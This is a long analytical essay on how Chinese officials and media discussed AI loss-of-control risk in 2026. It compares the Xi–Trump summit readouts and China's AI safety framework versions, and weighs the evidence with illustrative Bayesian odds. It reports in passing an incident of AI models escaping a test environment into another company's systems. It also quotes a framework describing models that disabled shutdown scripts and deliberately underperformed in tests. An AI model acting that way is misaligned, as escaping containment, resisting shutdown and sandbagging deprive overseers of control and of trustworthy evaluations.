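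On 27 November the journal's website published two extracts from the essay, 25 seconds apart, in its column Shi Shuo Xin Yu (是说新语). The first, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges face global AI governance?"), reproduces the first part of the essay word for word, including the sentence about survival. The second, 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Work together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), reproduces the proposals.

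Neither extract contains the middle part, where Qing Yuan attacks export controls. The editors may have dropped it because Xi and Trump had met in the meantime and a friendlier tone seemed appropriate, or they may have wanted one post on the problem and one on the solution. Readers of the extracts alone saw the warning about survival but not the complaint about export controls, though the second extract kept a milder line, also from Xi, against stretching the concept of national security. The selection is weak evidence against the view that the warning was there only to support the complaint.

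An article posted on the same website in June contradicts the essay's tone. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), from the magazine Red Flag Manuscripts, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. Yang listed panic about machines replacing humans among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and described AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own.

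The two articles do not directly contradict each other, because a tool without consciousness can still pursue a badly chosen goal. But a cadre who read in Yang's June article that fear of AI was a mistake would have read in Qing Yuan's November article that it was justified. Official opinion may have changed in between, but it is at least as likely that the Party had no settled view and its editors were publishing both sides of a debate.

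### Tracing the claim to its source

If official opinion did change, the obvious occasion was OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out of a restricted test environment and entered another company's computer systems. On 24 July Qiushi's website published a commentary on the incident by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI's possible loss of control?"). Zhong Yan is probably another pen name, since it sounds the same as the Chinese for "honest advice".

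Zhong Yan explained the incident with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips keeps taking materials, land and energy until it has ruined the planet. It removes whatever is in its way, without malice. Zhong Yan drew the practical lesson that even if everything people say to an AI is safe, the outcome may not be, because the system can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

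Zhong Yan then asked whether AI might really escape control and answered by citing foreigners. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent. Elon Musk had warned that AI might escape human control and threaten human survival once it reached general human ability. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thought people were projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan acknowledged the disagreement but wrote that more and more people saw the risk as real.

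Nearly everything in the November sentence already appears in the July commentary. The signs that models are breaking away from constraints match the OpenAI incident, the goals that differ from human expectations match Bostrom's paperclips, and the threat to survival matches Musk's warning. Only the "intelligence explosion" is missing from the commentary, and that idea also has a well-known foreign source.

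Chinese media passed on similar warnings in the following months. In September, Global Times ran a story taken from the American news site Axios about three researchers at the American company Anthropic who feared that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also accepted the OpenAI story. It warned the Chinese public that their own phones and computers might be the next targets, and said that investigators had needed a Chinese model to analyse the attack because American ones could not (translated by the newsletter Sinocism).

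Chinese readers also heard about the risk of human extinction from a Chinese researcher, not only from American news. On 4 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, the AI researcher Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, as 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reported. In January, Zeng had discussed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with a People's Daily commentator in Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"). Qing Yuan could have taken the warning about survival from Zeng, Musk or both.

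The claim about existing signs is different, because somebody must have observed them. Qing Yuan could have written it after reading the news in July, whether or not Chinese laboratories had secretly seen their own models escape human control in tests and told the leadership. The sentence was about equally likely to appear in either case, so it is almost no evidence about whether such tests took place. It does suggest that people in the official system believed OpenAI's account, which they could have dismissed as American marketing. They also had a motive to believe it, because the failure was an American one.

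The July commentary and the November essay both copy the same long passage on early warning, emergency response and human control from Xi, so that shared wording is not evidence of a common author. It is better to compare the texts after removing everything that comes from Xi's speeches. The November essay's sentence about survival remains after this step, and Qing Yuan must have chosen to include it, since the passage of Xi's speech that ChinaTalk translates goes no further than keeping AI under human control.

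According to the editorial credits, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming edited the July commentary and also planned the November extracts, a small but real link between the two. The page with the full essay lists other staff. Sheng and Zhou probably knew both texts well and found the warning worth repeating, but there is no sign that they wrote it.

The tone was softer in November than in July. Zhong Yan's July piece criticised the United States by name for paying too little attention to safety, and called the OpenAI incident proof of where that could lead. Qing Yuan's November essay referred only to "certain countries" and did not mention the incident. The journal has reasons to be more formal in print than on its website, but the softer language is also what we would expect if the author had the Shenzhen meeting in mind.

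### How readers received it

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay the strongest language on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His judgement is about the essay's wording and the outlet's rank, so it can be right whether or not Chinese leaders believe the warning, and regardless of who Qing Yuan is. People's Daily is just as prominent, but its January article was a conversation with a scientist who spoke as an individual.

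The essay announces no rule, budget or restriction and doesn't call for slowing down, so sceptics are right that it isn't a change of policy. They can also read it as the journal's own view, but the author, Qing Yuan, hasn't been identified, so readers can't tell whether Qing Yuan speaks for the journal, for another institution or only for themselves.

Some Chinese readers preferred "burst" to "explosion", which made the sentence less dramatic than it had looked in English. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were discussing self-improving AI as a goal. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the same post, jacquesthibs suggests that Chinese companies now expect AI to reach human level but mostly don't expect it to go far beyond, which may explain why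 the prospect worries them less. If the essay had been a coded order to the industry to avoid self-improvement, company leaders would have had good reason to stop talking about it.

Other Chinese writers doubted that the technology was so powerful. In a policy journal that autumn, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that current models could handle only explicit, repetitive tasks and that heavy American spending had barely raised productivity outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews. Jiang and Qing Yuan disagree about what AI can do, so they can hardly both be stating an agreed Party position on it.

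### Putting numbers on the evidence

Some illustrative figures can help estimate how far the essay should change a reader's mind about China's leaders. Suppose that before 16 November a reader thought there was a 30 percent chance that the leaders take loss of control seriously, meaning that it would affect decisions they care about. Suppose also that the essay was twice as likely to appear if the leaders take it seriously as if they don't.

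- Prior odds: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43
- Posterior odds: 0.43 × 2 ≈ 0.86
- Posterior probability: 0.86 ÷ 1.86 ≈ **46 percent**

A likelihood ratio of two is modest because the essay could easily have appeared even if China's leaders were indifferent to the risk. Xi had already spoken about keeping AI under human control, the OpenAI incident was public, and an essay calling for cooperation needed a frightening example. The ratio is above one because editors would be more willing to print a sentence about human survival if they had heard that their superiors shared the worry. Readers who disagree can substitute their own ratio. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the starting probability of 30 percent to about 34 percent, and a ratio of 5 would raise it to about 68 percent.

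The extract of 27 November contains the same sentence, and it is tempting to multiply by two again:

- 0.43 × 2 × 2 ≈ 1.71
- 1.71 ÷ 2.71 ≈ **63 percent**

This is a mistake, because the second ratio has to compare how likely the extract was under each explanation, given that the essay had already appeared. Once the essay was in print, the website's editors were likely to reuse it whatever the leaders believed, so the right ratio is close to one.

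The ratio may be slightly above one, because anyone senior who disliked the sentence would have had eleven days to have it cut, and the editors repeated it in full. A ratio of 1.1 would bring the probability to about 49 percent. Foreign articles that quote the essay deserve no additional weight, because their writers learned about it from Qiushi.

The Ministry of State Security's warning is harder to assess. It relies on the same OpenAI disclosure as the July commentary, so it does not provide additional evidence that an AI escaped control. But a separate institution chose to publish it for Chinese readers in its own words, which makes it partly independent evidence that officials accept the story, though an intelligence agency that warns people about their phones is also promoting the need for its own work.

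## The Xi–Trump talks of 2026: two governments' accounts compared

Xi and Trump discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Qiushi essay appeared. Officials on both sides described the talks, so outsiders can compare their accounts. If both governments report an agreement, it almost certainly exists. If only one does, there may have been no agreement, that government may have exaggerated, or the other may have kept the agreement quiet or thought it less important.

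Comparing the two accounts shows more about what the governments committed to than about what they believe. A government may accept a hotline for AI accidents because it fears them or because it wants the summit to go smoothly.

### Washington, September 2026

On the morning of the Washington talks, Trump wrote on social media that "Super Intelligence (SI)", his new name for AI, would be a big topic but he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026).

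Xinhua's Chinese readout of the talks differs from Trump's account. In it, Xi called both countries major AI powers that should develop their own strengths "rather than guard against each other", probably a complaint about American export controls. He proposed that they continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, and said that humans must keep control of it. But the readout contains no request for a treaty or a binding rule, so Trump may have exaggerated China's position without inventing it.

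The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit at 11:29 pm Washington time on Friday 25 September. China's list of results followed on Saturday, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts are nearly identical on AI. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

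Diplomats must have negotiated this passage, and each government then inserted its own word for the technology. The only other difference is the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and China promised "in November 2026".

The shared wording is strong evidence that the deal exists, but it shows little about how seriously either government takes the danger. Neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese list covers the difficult part, which is defining an incident. Stan (2026) points out the fact sheet's omission in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If a model escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test environment, neither text would require China to report it.

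The list of eight results omits Xi's remarks about misuse and human control. Chinese readouts usually separate what Xi "pointed out", what the visitor "said" and what "the two sides agreed", and the remarks about human control are attributed only to Xi. China's own account therefore presents human control of AI as a Chinese proposal in September, not an agreed result.

### The reply about "super intelligence"

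The White House also announced that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not include this. That evening the Chinese foreign ministry posted a reply to a journalist's question on its website. The Hong Kong China News Agency reported it at 7:51 pm Beijing time, a little over eight hours after the White House published its fact sheet. Chinese officials therefore had time to read the American claim and decide how to answer it.

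In the Chinese text, which Qiushi's website reposted the next day, the journalist asks about America's use of "super intelligence" in presenting the results of the visit, but does not mention that the White House had said Xi agreed to the term. The spokesperson answers that China "attaches importance to the American side's position and also respects the American side's *tifa*". The spokesperson adds that the technology is still developing and that all parties can exchange views and "seek consensus" in light of the latest situation.

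The ministry called "super intelligence" the American side's *tifa*, or fixed official phrase, and so avoided both adopting the term and contradicting Trump. People also don't normally need to seek consensus on something they have already agreed on.

Xinhua's English version, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), translates *tifa* as "choice of the term", so foreign readers miss its association with official phrasing.

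During the talks, Trump may have explained the new name and mistaken a polite nod for agreement. Xi may have agreed that Americans could use it in joint business. Or Xi may have accepted it for both countries while his officials kept using the old name out of habit, though this is hard to believe because they copy his phrases word for word. A real agreement on the term is unlikely, since the Chinese list uses "AI" even in English.

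China's reply that it respects the term does not necessarily mean it accepts that AI far beyond human ability exists or is close. According to The Korea Times, Trump wanted the change because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the old term, and the White House announced the order in another *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name covers everything that Americans used to call AI, including ordinary software, so even if China had fully adopted it, that would not have shown what Chinese officials think AI can do.

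They also had a reason to avoid the term, regardless of what they believed. Its Chinese translation, 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), is also a common translation of the technical term "superintelligence". If a ministry applied it to all AI, Chinese readers might conclude that machines far beyond human ability already existed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ministry would give such a polite answer 90 percent of the time if China's leaders expected superintelligence soon, and 95 percent of the time if they thought the idea was nonsense. The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so the reply should barely change anyone's estimate of what the leaders believe. A Chinese ministry's use of the term for its own budgets and programmes, or an internal order for officials to prepare for such systems, would be more informative.

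The one visible effect of the reply was that Chinese editors apparently began to respect the American term "Super Intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks. Xinhua's September readout had him saying 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence, although he had used the American term in writing that same morning. In the Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump says 超级智能 (superintelligence), while Xi still says 人工智能.

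### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the Shenzhen readout, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase about human control is stronger than the September wording, which was mainly about people misusing AI. Xi had already used it in his July speech, so its return in November doesn't by itself show growing concern.

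According to the same readout, Trump wanted more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The paragraph on the two sides' agreements covers a plan of action for the overall relationship and does not mention AI.

The American account of Shenzhen comes mostly from remarks, which are not fully consistent. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not name anyone who said so. It also reports Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) publicised an interview that Trump gave Fox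 News from Shenzhen "last night". Evening in America is morning in China, so he probably gave the interview before the afternoon meeting. If so, it cannot show what the leaders agreed.

The most specific claim came a day later from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who had handled the incident channel in talks before the September summit. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout contains nothing about military AI.

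Bessent described the agreement in three ways during one interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". These promises differ, since a ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break the first but probably not the other two. He was probably not reading from an agreed text, given how much his descriptions varied.

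### The two accounts side by side

| Stated by | Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Both | Channel for incidents (September) | Announced | Announced |
| US only | Both leaders will say "super intelligence" (September) | Announced as agreed | China "respects" the American term |
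| US only | Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's remarks | Absent |
| China only | Joint prevention of misuse (September) | Trump saw no need for new guardrails | Proposed by Xi |
| China only | AI in general under human control (both meetings) | Bessent spoke only of military uses | Called for by Xi |
| China only | No "guarding against each other" (September) | Tighter chip controls in November | Called for by Xi |
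| Neither government's text | "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Press report with no named speaker | Absent |
| Neither | What counts as an incident | Undefined | Undefined |
| Neither | What "super intelligence" means | Trump said they did not define it | Undefined |

The three points in the "China only" rows are things Xi wanted, and China never recorded them as agreed. The simplest explanation for the difference on misuse and human control is that the governments emphasised different things. Trump had just told the public that existing law was enough, so his officials had little reason to advertise Xi's request for safeguards. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A sentence about jointly preventing misuse might have sounded like a step towards that.

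The two governments clearly did not agree on "guarding against each other". The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

The "minimum guardrails" are the weakest item in the table. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that in September Trump expected no moves on guardrails, so a real agreement eight weeks later would have been a considerable change. The phrase might be an official's name for the principle Bessent described the next day, or it might refer to the dialogue and incident channel from September, or just to a friendly exchange. Without an identified speaker or a text, readers can't tell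 which, so the phrase shouldn't count as a second confirmation of what Bessent said.

### Bessent's claim and the talks of 2024

China made a similar commitment on 16 November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their own accounts of the meeting, so the evidence for it does not depend on one official's memory.

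That statement followed a much less harmonious meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the two governments' first formal talks on AI. They issued no joint statement. Each side called the talks constructive, then published a complaint that, read alone, would have made its own country look worried and the other look guilty. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

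The Lima statement of 2024 contained no means of checking compliance, and that year's Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. The dialogue of September 2026 revived the idea of talks. Its wording suggests that some were already under way, since Xi spoke of "continuing" them and both governments promised a "next" exchange. It is unclear whether that exchange has happened. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' own November meeting. If so, the governments may consider the promise kept. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor progress on the incident channel.

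The 2024 precedent makes Bessent's claim of agreement more plausible, because China had already accepted human control for the most dangerous weapons, and Xi was now asking for human control of AI in general. But in 2024 China published the point at once, which makes its silence this time more significant.

There are at least four ways to explain the difference between Bessent's account and the Chinese one:

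- Xi said only what the readout records, that AI must always remain under human control, and Bessent turned it into a military agreement.
- Xi did agree about military decisions, but China kept it quiet, perhaps because its armed forces had not settled the wording or because it wanted to save the announcement for a later document.
- Xi agreed in passing, and Chinese officials thought it too obvious to record.
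- Bessent exaggerated. He was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds on whether Xi clearly agreed to human involvement in major military operations. Bessent's claim might be three times as likely if Xi did agree as if he didn't. China's silence might be half as likely if Xi agreed, because China would probably have published such an agreement about half the time and would almost certainly have been silent if there was none. The odds become 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a probability of 60 percent. Bessent's claim alone would have given 75 percent, so the silence weakens his claim but doesn't refute it.

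Even if Bessent was right, the agreement would not show that China's leaders expect AI to escape control. Generals have reason to keep humans in charge of major operations anyway, because they want their own orders obeyed. A promise that nobody can check is also easy to make.

### How far to trust a single readout

Both governments' readouts are selective. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* reports that the American account of the May 2026 summit in Beijing left out Taiwan, which had reportedly featured prominently in the talks. The omission was therefore not proof that the leaders had not discussed Taiwan. China has also made it a policy to keep quiet about some subjects, such as its Made in China 2025 industrial plan.

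A government also chooses which of the other leader's words to publish. According to the Chinese readout from September, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should keep talking about it. He may well have said this, but he was publicly playing down fears about AI that week, and the remark fits China's case for cooperation so well that it needs a second source.

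Readouts appear quickly. The Shenzhen meeting took place in the afternoon, and the full Chinese text was online by 4:20 pm. Officials had probably drafted most of Xi's part beforehand, so it may not reflect what he stressed in the meeting.

The language versions differ too. Xinhua's English account of Shenzhen, which Guangming Online carried as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is shorter than the Chinese. It omits Xi's advice to manage differences constructively and prevent conflicts from escalating, as well as Trump's remark that America and China are both very strong. It also moves Taiwan from the middle of Xi's remarks to the end, but keeps the whole sentence about AI. The sentence's presence in both versions is evidence that Xi's warning was meant for Chinese readers as well as foreigners, but it doesn't show how much the risk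 worries him.

In that sentence, the translators rendered *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", as "security", so an English reader may think of hackers and spies where a Chinese reader might also think of accidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) uses "safety" in the headline and "security risks" in the line below. The rest of Xi's sentence, about human control, shows that he did not mean only hackers.

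Later documents may correct this analysis. In September the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and in November the leaders promised a plan of action for the whole relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If Bessent's principle appears in a Chinese text from any of these, China's silence about it on 19 November will look like a delay. If the memorandum and the plan are both published without it, Bessent most likely heard a general remark about human control and reported it as a military agreement.

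## Official warnings of July to September 2026 and what was done about them

In the ten weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Chinese officials gave several public warnings about different dangers of AI. Xi told foreign guests in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI threatened China's political system. A standards committee warned that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Meanwhile, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development.

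Officials who believe a warning should be willing to give something up to act on it. We can therefore compare these warnings with rules, spending and enforcement, as well as with each other.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke on 17 July at the opening of the World AI Conference, addressing "distinguished colleagues and guests". His offers to developing countries included 5,000 training places and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The Chinese text was online by early afternoon, and Xinhua's English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), followed a few hours later.

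Xi made few claims about AI capabilities in the speech. He said that AI was moving "from the digital world into the physical world" and that China's core AI industries were worth more than a trillion yuan. He also asked four questions about the technology. In Chinese, the first is how humans should get along with machines when machines begin to think, which leaves open whether any have begun. The official English version, "How to get along with thinking machines?", implies that such machines already exist.

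Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to "prevent loss of control" (防范失控). He did not say that anyone had lost control of an AI system or soon would.

One of ChinaTalk's writers suspected that the speech was meant to manage foreigners, like Xi's 2017 address to the World Economic Forum. In that address Xi offered China as a counterweight to American tariffs, and China then used economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia. The comparison gives good reason to doubt Xi's praise of open-source AI, because China could abandon open source once its models become useful as weapons. It gives less reason to doubt the passage about risk, because Chinese officials had used much of that language at home before the Shanghai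 speech.

In June, People's Daily had quoted Xi on the need to assess and prevent the potential risks of AI. In Shanghai, Xi divided those risks into "inherent" (内生) and "secondary" (衍生) ones. These are technical categories from the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee publishes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The 2025 version of the framework also contained the principle of "preventing loss of control". Xi's speechwriters probably drew on the regulator's vocabulary rather than inventing the passage for the guests.

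### How the speech became guidance

Chinese grammar made it easy to turn Xi's proposals to foreigners into instructions for officials. The English reads "We should take seriously" the risks of AI, but the Chinese has no subject, only *yao* (要, "must" or "should") and a verb. Party directives use the same construction, so editors could reprint the sentence for officials unchanged.

Two days after the speech, Xinhua published a commentary on the passage about risk. It called Xi's words an "important thesis" that showed the direction and path for controlling AI, and it listed Chinese laws and standards as examples of the same approach. In August, 中国网 ran an article on AI in a series about how the country was acting on "the General Secretary's concerns". The series used Xi's Party title, although he had spoken in Shanghai as president, the title he uses with foreigners.

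By September officials were using parts of the speech in their own documents. The new version of the framework opens with a sentence taken almost word for word from the speech, promises to seek answers to Xi's four questions, and repeats the passage on human control as one of its principles. An essay on cybersecurity in People's Daily on 4 November also began with Xi's questions.

The repetition shows that the speech had authority inside China, but the copied lines are not independent evidence that officials fear losing control of AI. For example, Zou Xuegeng, a law professor, ended a Guangming Daily article with Xi's image of a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. The article is about AI fakes, court rules, fraud and liability, and has nothing to do with AI escaping human control.

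### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay, written in Chinese and addressed to officials, appeared on 13 September in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. In Cowhig's translation, Chen tells them to "thoroughly study and understand" Xi's instructions on AI. Chen first quotes an instruction Xi gave the Politburo in April 2025, not a line from the Shanghai speech. Caixin presented the essay as part of carrying out the national security section of the new five-year plan.

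Chen named six risks, which the finance site JRJ lists in this order:

1. Hostile forces use faked videos and automated accounts to spread rumours, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users leak data through foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries monopolise the technology and restrict others' access to it.
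5. Automated decisions and biased algorithms disrupt social governance, and the law cannot keep up.
6. AI changes how wars are fought.

The most specific capability claim is in the second item. Chen wrote that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, marked a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. Chen added that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk, link them into a route of attack and complete complex hacking tasks. American officials had been worried too. According to ChinaTalk, Mythos's potential for cyberattacks led the White House to set up what amounted to compulsory approval for the most advanced models.

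The essay does not mention human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). In most of Chen's examples, the danger comes from people who use AI against China.

Three days later China Daily published an English account, *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). It covered all six subjects but left out the names of the two American models, Chen's reference to American technology companies, and the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, which he had used as his example of military AI. The newspaper may have cut these details only to shorten the essay, but they were the ones most likely to annoy Americans, and Xi was due in Washington eight days later.

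Chinese officials got a sharper version of the warning than English readers did. If Chinese warnings about powerful AI were mainly a show for foreigners, we would expect the most alarming claim to be at least as prominent in English as in Chinese, so this difference is some evidence that Chen believed American models had become dangerous. But the ministry also stood to gain, since Chen asked for stronger security reviews and a national platform to supervise AI security, both of which could expand its responsibilities.

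### The rejection of a slowdown

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed the idea of slowing frontier AI development. Beijing dismissed the idea on about the same day that Chen's essay was making news, Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, that Beijing called some of the American warnings "fearmongering" and saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

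This is the hardest of the four positions to place on the ladder of sources. Thorbecke attributes "fearmongering" to "Beijing" without naming a speaker or document. Global Times attacked Anthropic's proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, but that newspaper does not reliably speak for the leadership. The rejection was a reply to Americans and dealt more with their motives than with what AI can do. "Fearmongering" might mean that the danger is imaginary, or that it is real and Americans are exaggerating it for their own benefit.

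A government can believe AI is dangerous and still reject a slowdown. If it expects AI to become both dangerous and powerful, it may be even less willing to let a rival keep its lead. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, offered another reason not to slow down. Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can "also feel the risks" that American companies discuss. On that view, the risks are real but still mainly an American problem.

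### The framework in 2024, 2025 and 2026

On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, the standards committee TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft it.

The committee has published a version every September since 2024, so readers can follow how its language changed. The wording for the first two versions comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The wording for the third comes from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) and Thorbecke's quotations from its English half.

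| Version | What it contains on loss of control | What the committee added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | It "could not be ruled out" that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | The first explicit scenario of this kind |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI could make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things | The leap, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
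| 3.0 (2026) | AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), and whether its development will outrun human control needs "attention and vigilance" | The claim that acceleration has begun, Xi's passage on human control, and separate sections on agents and robots |

In 2026 the committee stated as fact that models and algorithms were learning and optimising on their own and improving themselves recursively (自我递归提升), whereas in 2024 and 2025 it had described what might happen one day. It still left loss of control as an open question. The Chinese phrase is much closer to the technical idea of self-improving AI than the ambiguous term in the Qiushi essay two months later, and the essay's author could have taken the idea from the committee's statement.

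Version 3.0 also describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed badly in tests, or broke out of isolation and entered real computer systems. The last example matches the OpenAI incident in July. The committee attributes these cases to "industry reports" and names no company. As with the Qiushi essay, all of this could have come from foreign news.

Thorbecke thinks the English translation was "clearly aimed" at Western audiences. That is reasonable for the English half, but the document also has 48 pages in Chinese, with separate advice for those who develop, install, run and use AI in China. The Chinese preface also includes the warning about self-acceleration. A committee that wanted only to impress foreigners could have made that preface milder.

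The framework's principles name the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority", and it does not call for a halt to AI development. It also lists American-style export controls among the risks to AI supply chains.

### Audience, agency interest or disagreement

Chen's essay appeared in one version for Chinese officials and another for China Daily's foreign readers. Only the version for officials named the American models. Since both versions have the same author, the difference in audience probably explains the omission.

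Chen began with political subversion, while TC260 began with technical faults in models and discussed AI leaving human control. Their audience does not explain the difference, because both wrote for officials and companies in China, within a day of each other, and the same regulator published Chen's essay and guided the committee's work. Their jobs explain it better, since a security minister looks for enemies and a standards committee looks for defects. The Cyberspace Administration itself had named five areas of AI risk on 1 September, as 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported, so there was no single official list for them to copy.

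Chen's and TC260's claims could both be true, so they do not establish a disagreement. Chen did not deny that AI might escape control, and TC260 did not deny that enemies might misuse it. Chen's silence about extinction is weak evidence of doubt, because the subject is outside the ministry's usual work. However, a minister who thought human survival was at stake might well have included it among the six risks.

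There are better signs of disagreement about openness. In Shanghai, Xi encouraged open-source AI. Ten days earlier, according to ChinaTalk, Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Anyone can download an open model, so China cannot fully pursue both policies for the same model. Officials may not have settled the matter by July, or they may have intended to keep ordinary models open and restrict only the strongest.

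### What followed

Measures in force before July show what regulators had already taken seriously enough to act on, but they cannot be responses to the summer's warnings. The table separates completed measures from proposals and promises.

| Measure | Status | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling rules for AI-made content | In force for over a year by September 2026 | Fakes and rumours |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Failures of network security, with a general clause on AI |
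| Joint guidelines on AI agents | Issued in May 2026 | Agents that misbehave or that attackers manipulate |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | Issued on 7 September 2026 | Harm to individuals, including from fakes |
| Framework 3.0 | Issued on 14 September 2026, voluntary | Nearly everything, including loss of control |
| AI security supervision platform | Proposed by Chen in September | Security threats in general |
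| Limits on foreign access to top models | Under consideration in July, according to Reuters | Probably misuse, especially hacking |
| A broader AI law | Promised, most recently in November | Not yet clear |

The Cybersecurity Law has the most obvious penalties. Zou writes that network operators who neglect their security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially serious, and the individuals responsible up to 1 million. These fines are for failing to protect networks. The law's article on AI commits the state to supporting research, monitoring risks and strengthening supervision, but the passage Zou quotes sets no limit on how powerful or independent a model may be.

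The Supreme People's Court opinion came after Xi's speech and is practical. Under it, creating and using a recognisable digital likeness of someone without their consent is an infringement. A company whose AI generates defamatory text is liable if it does not act after the victim complains. These rules would be useful even if nobody believed AI could escape control.

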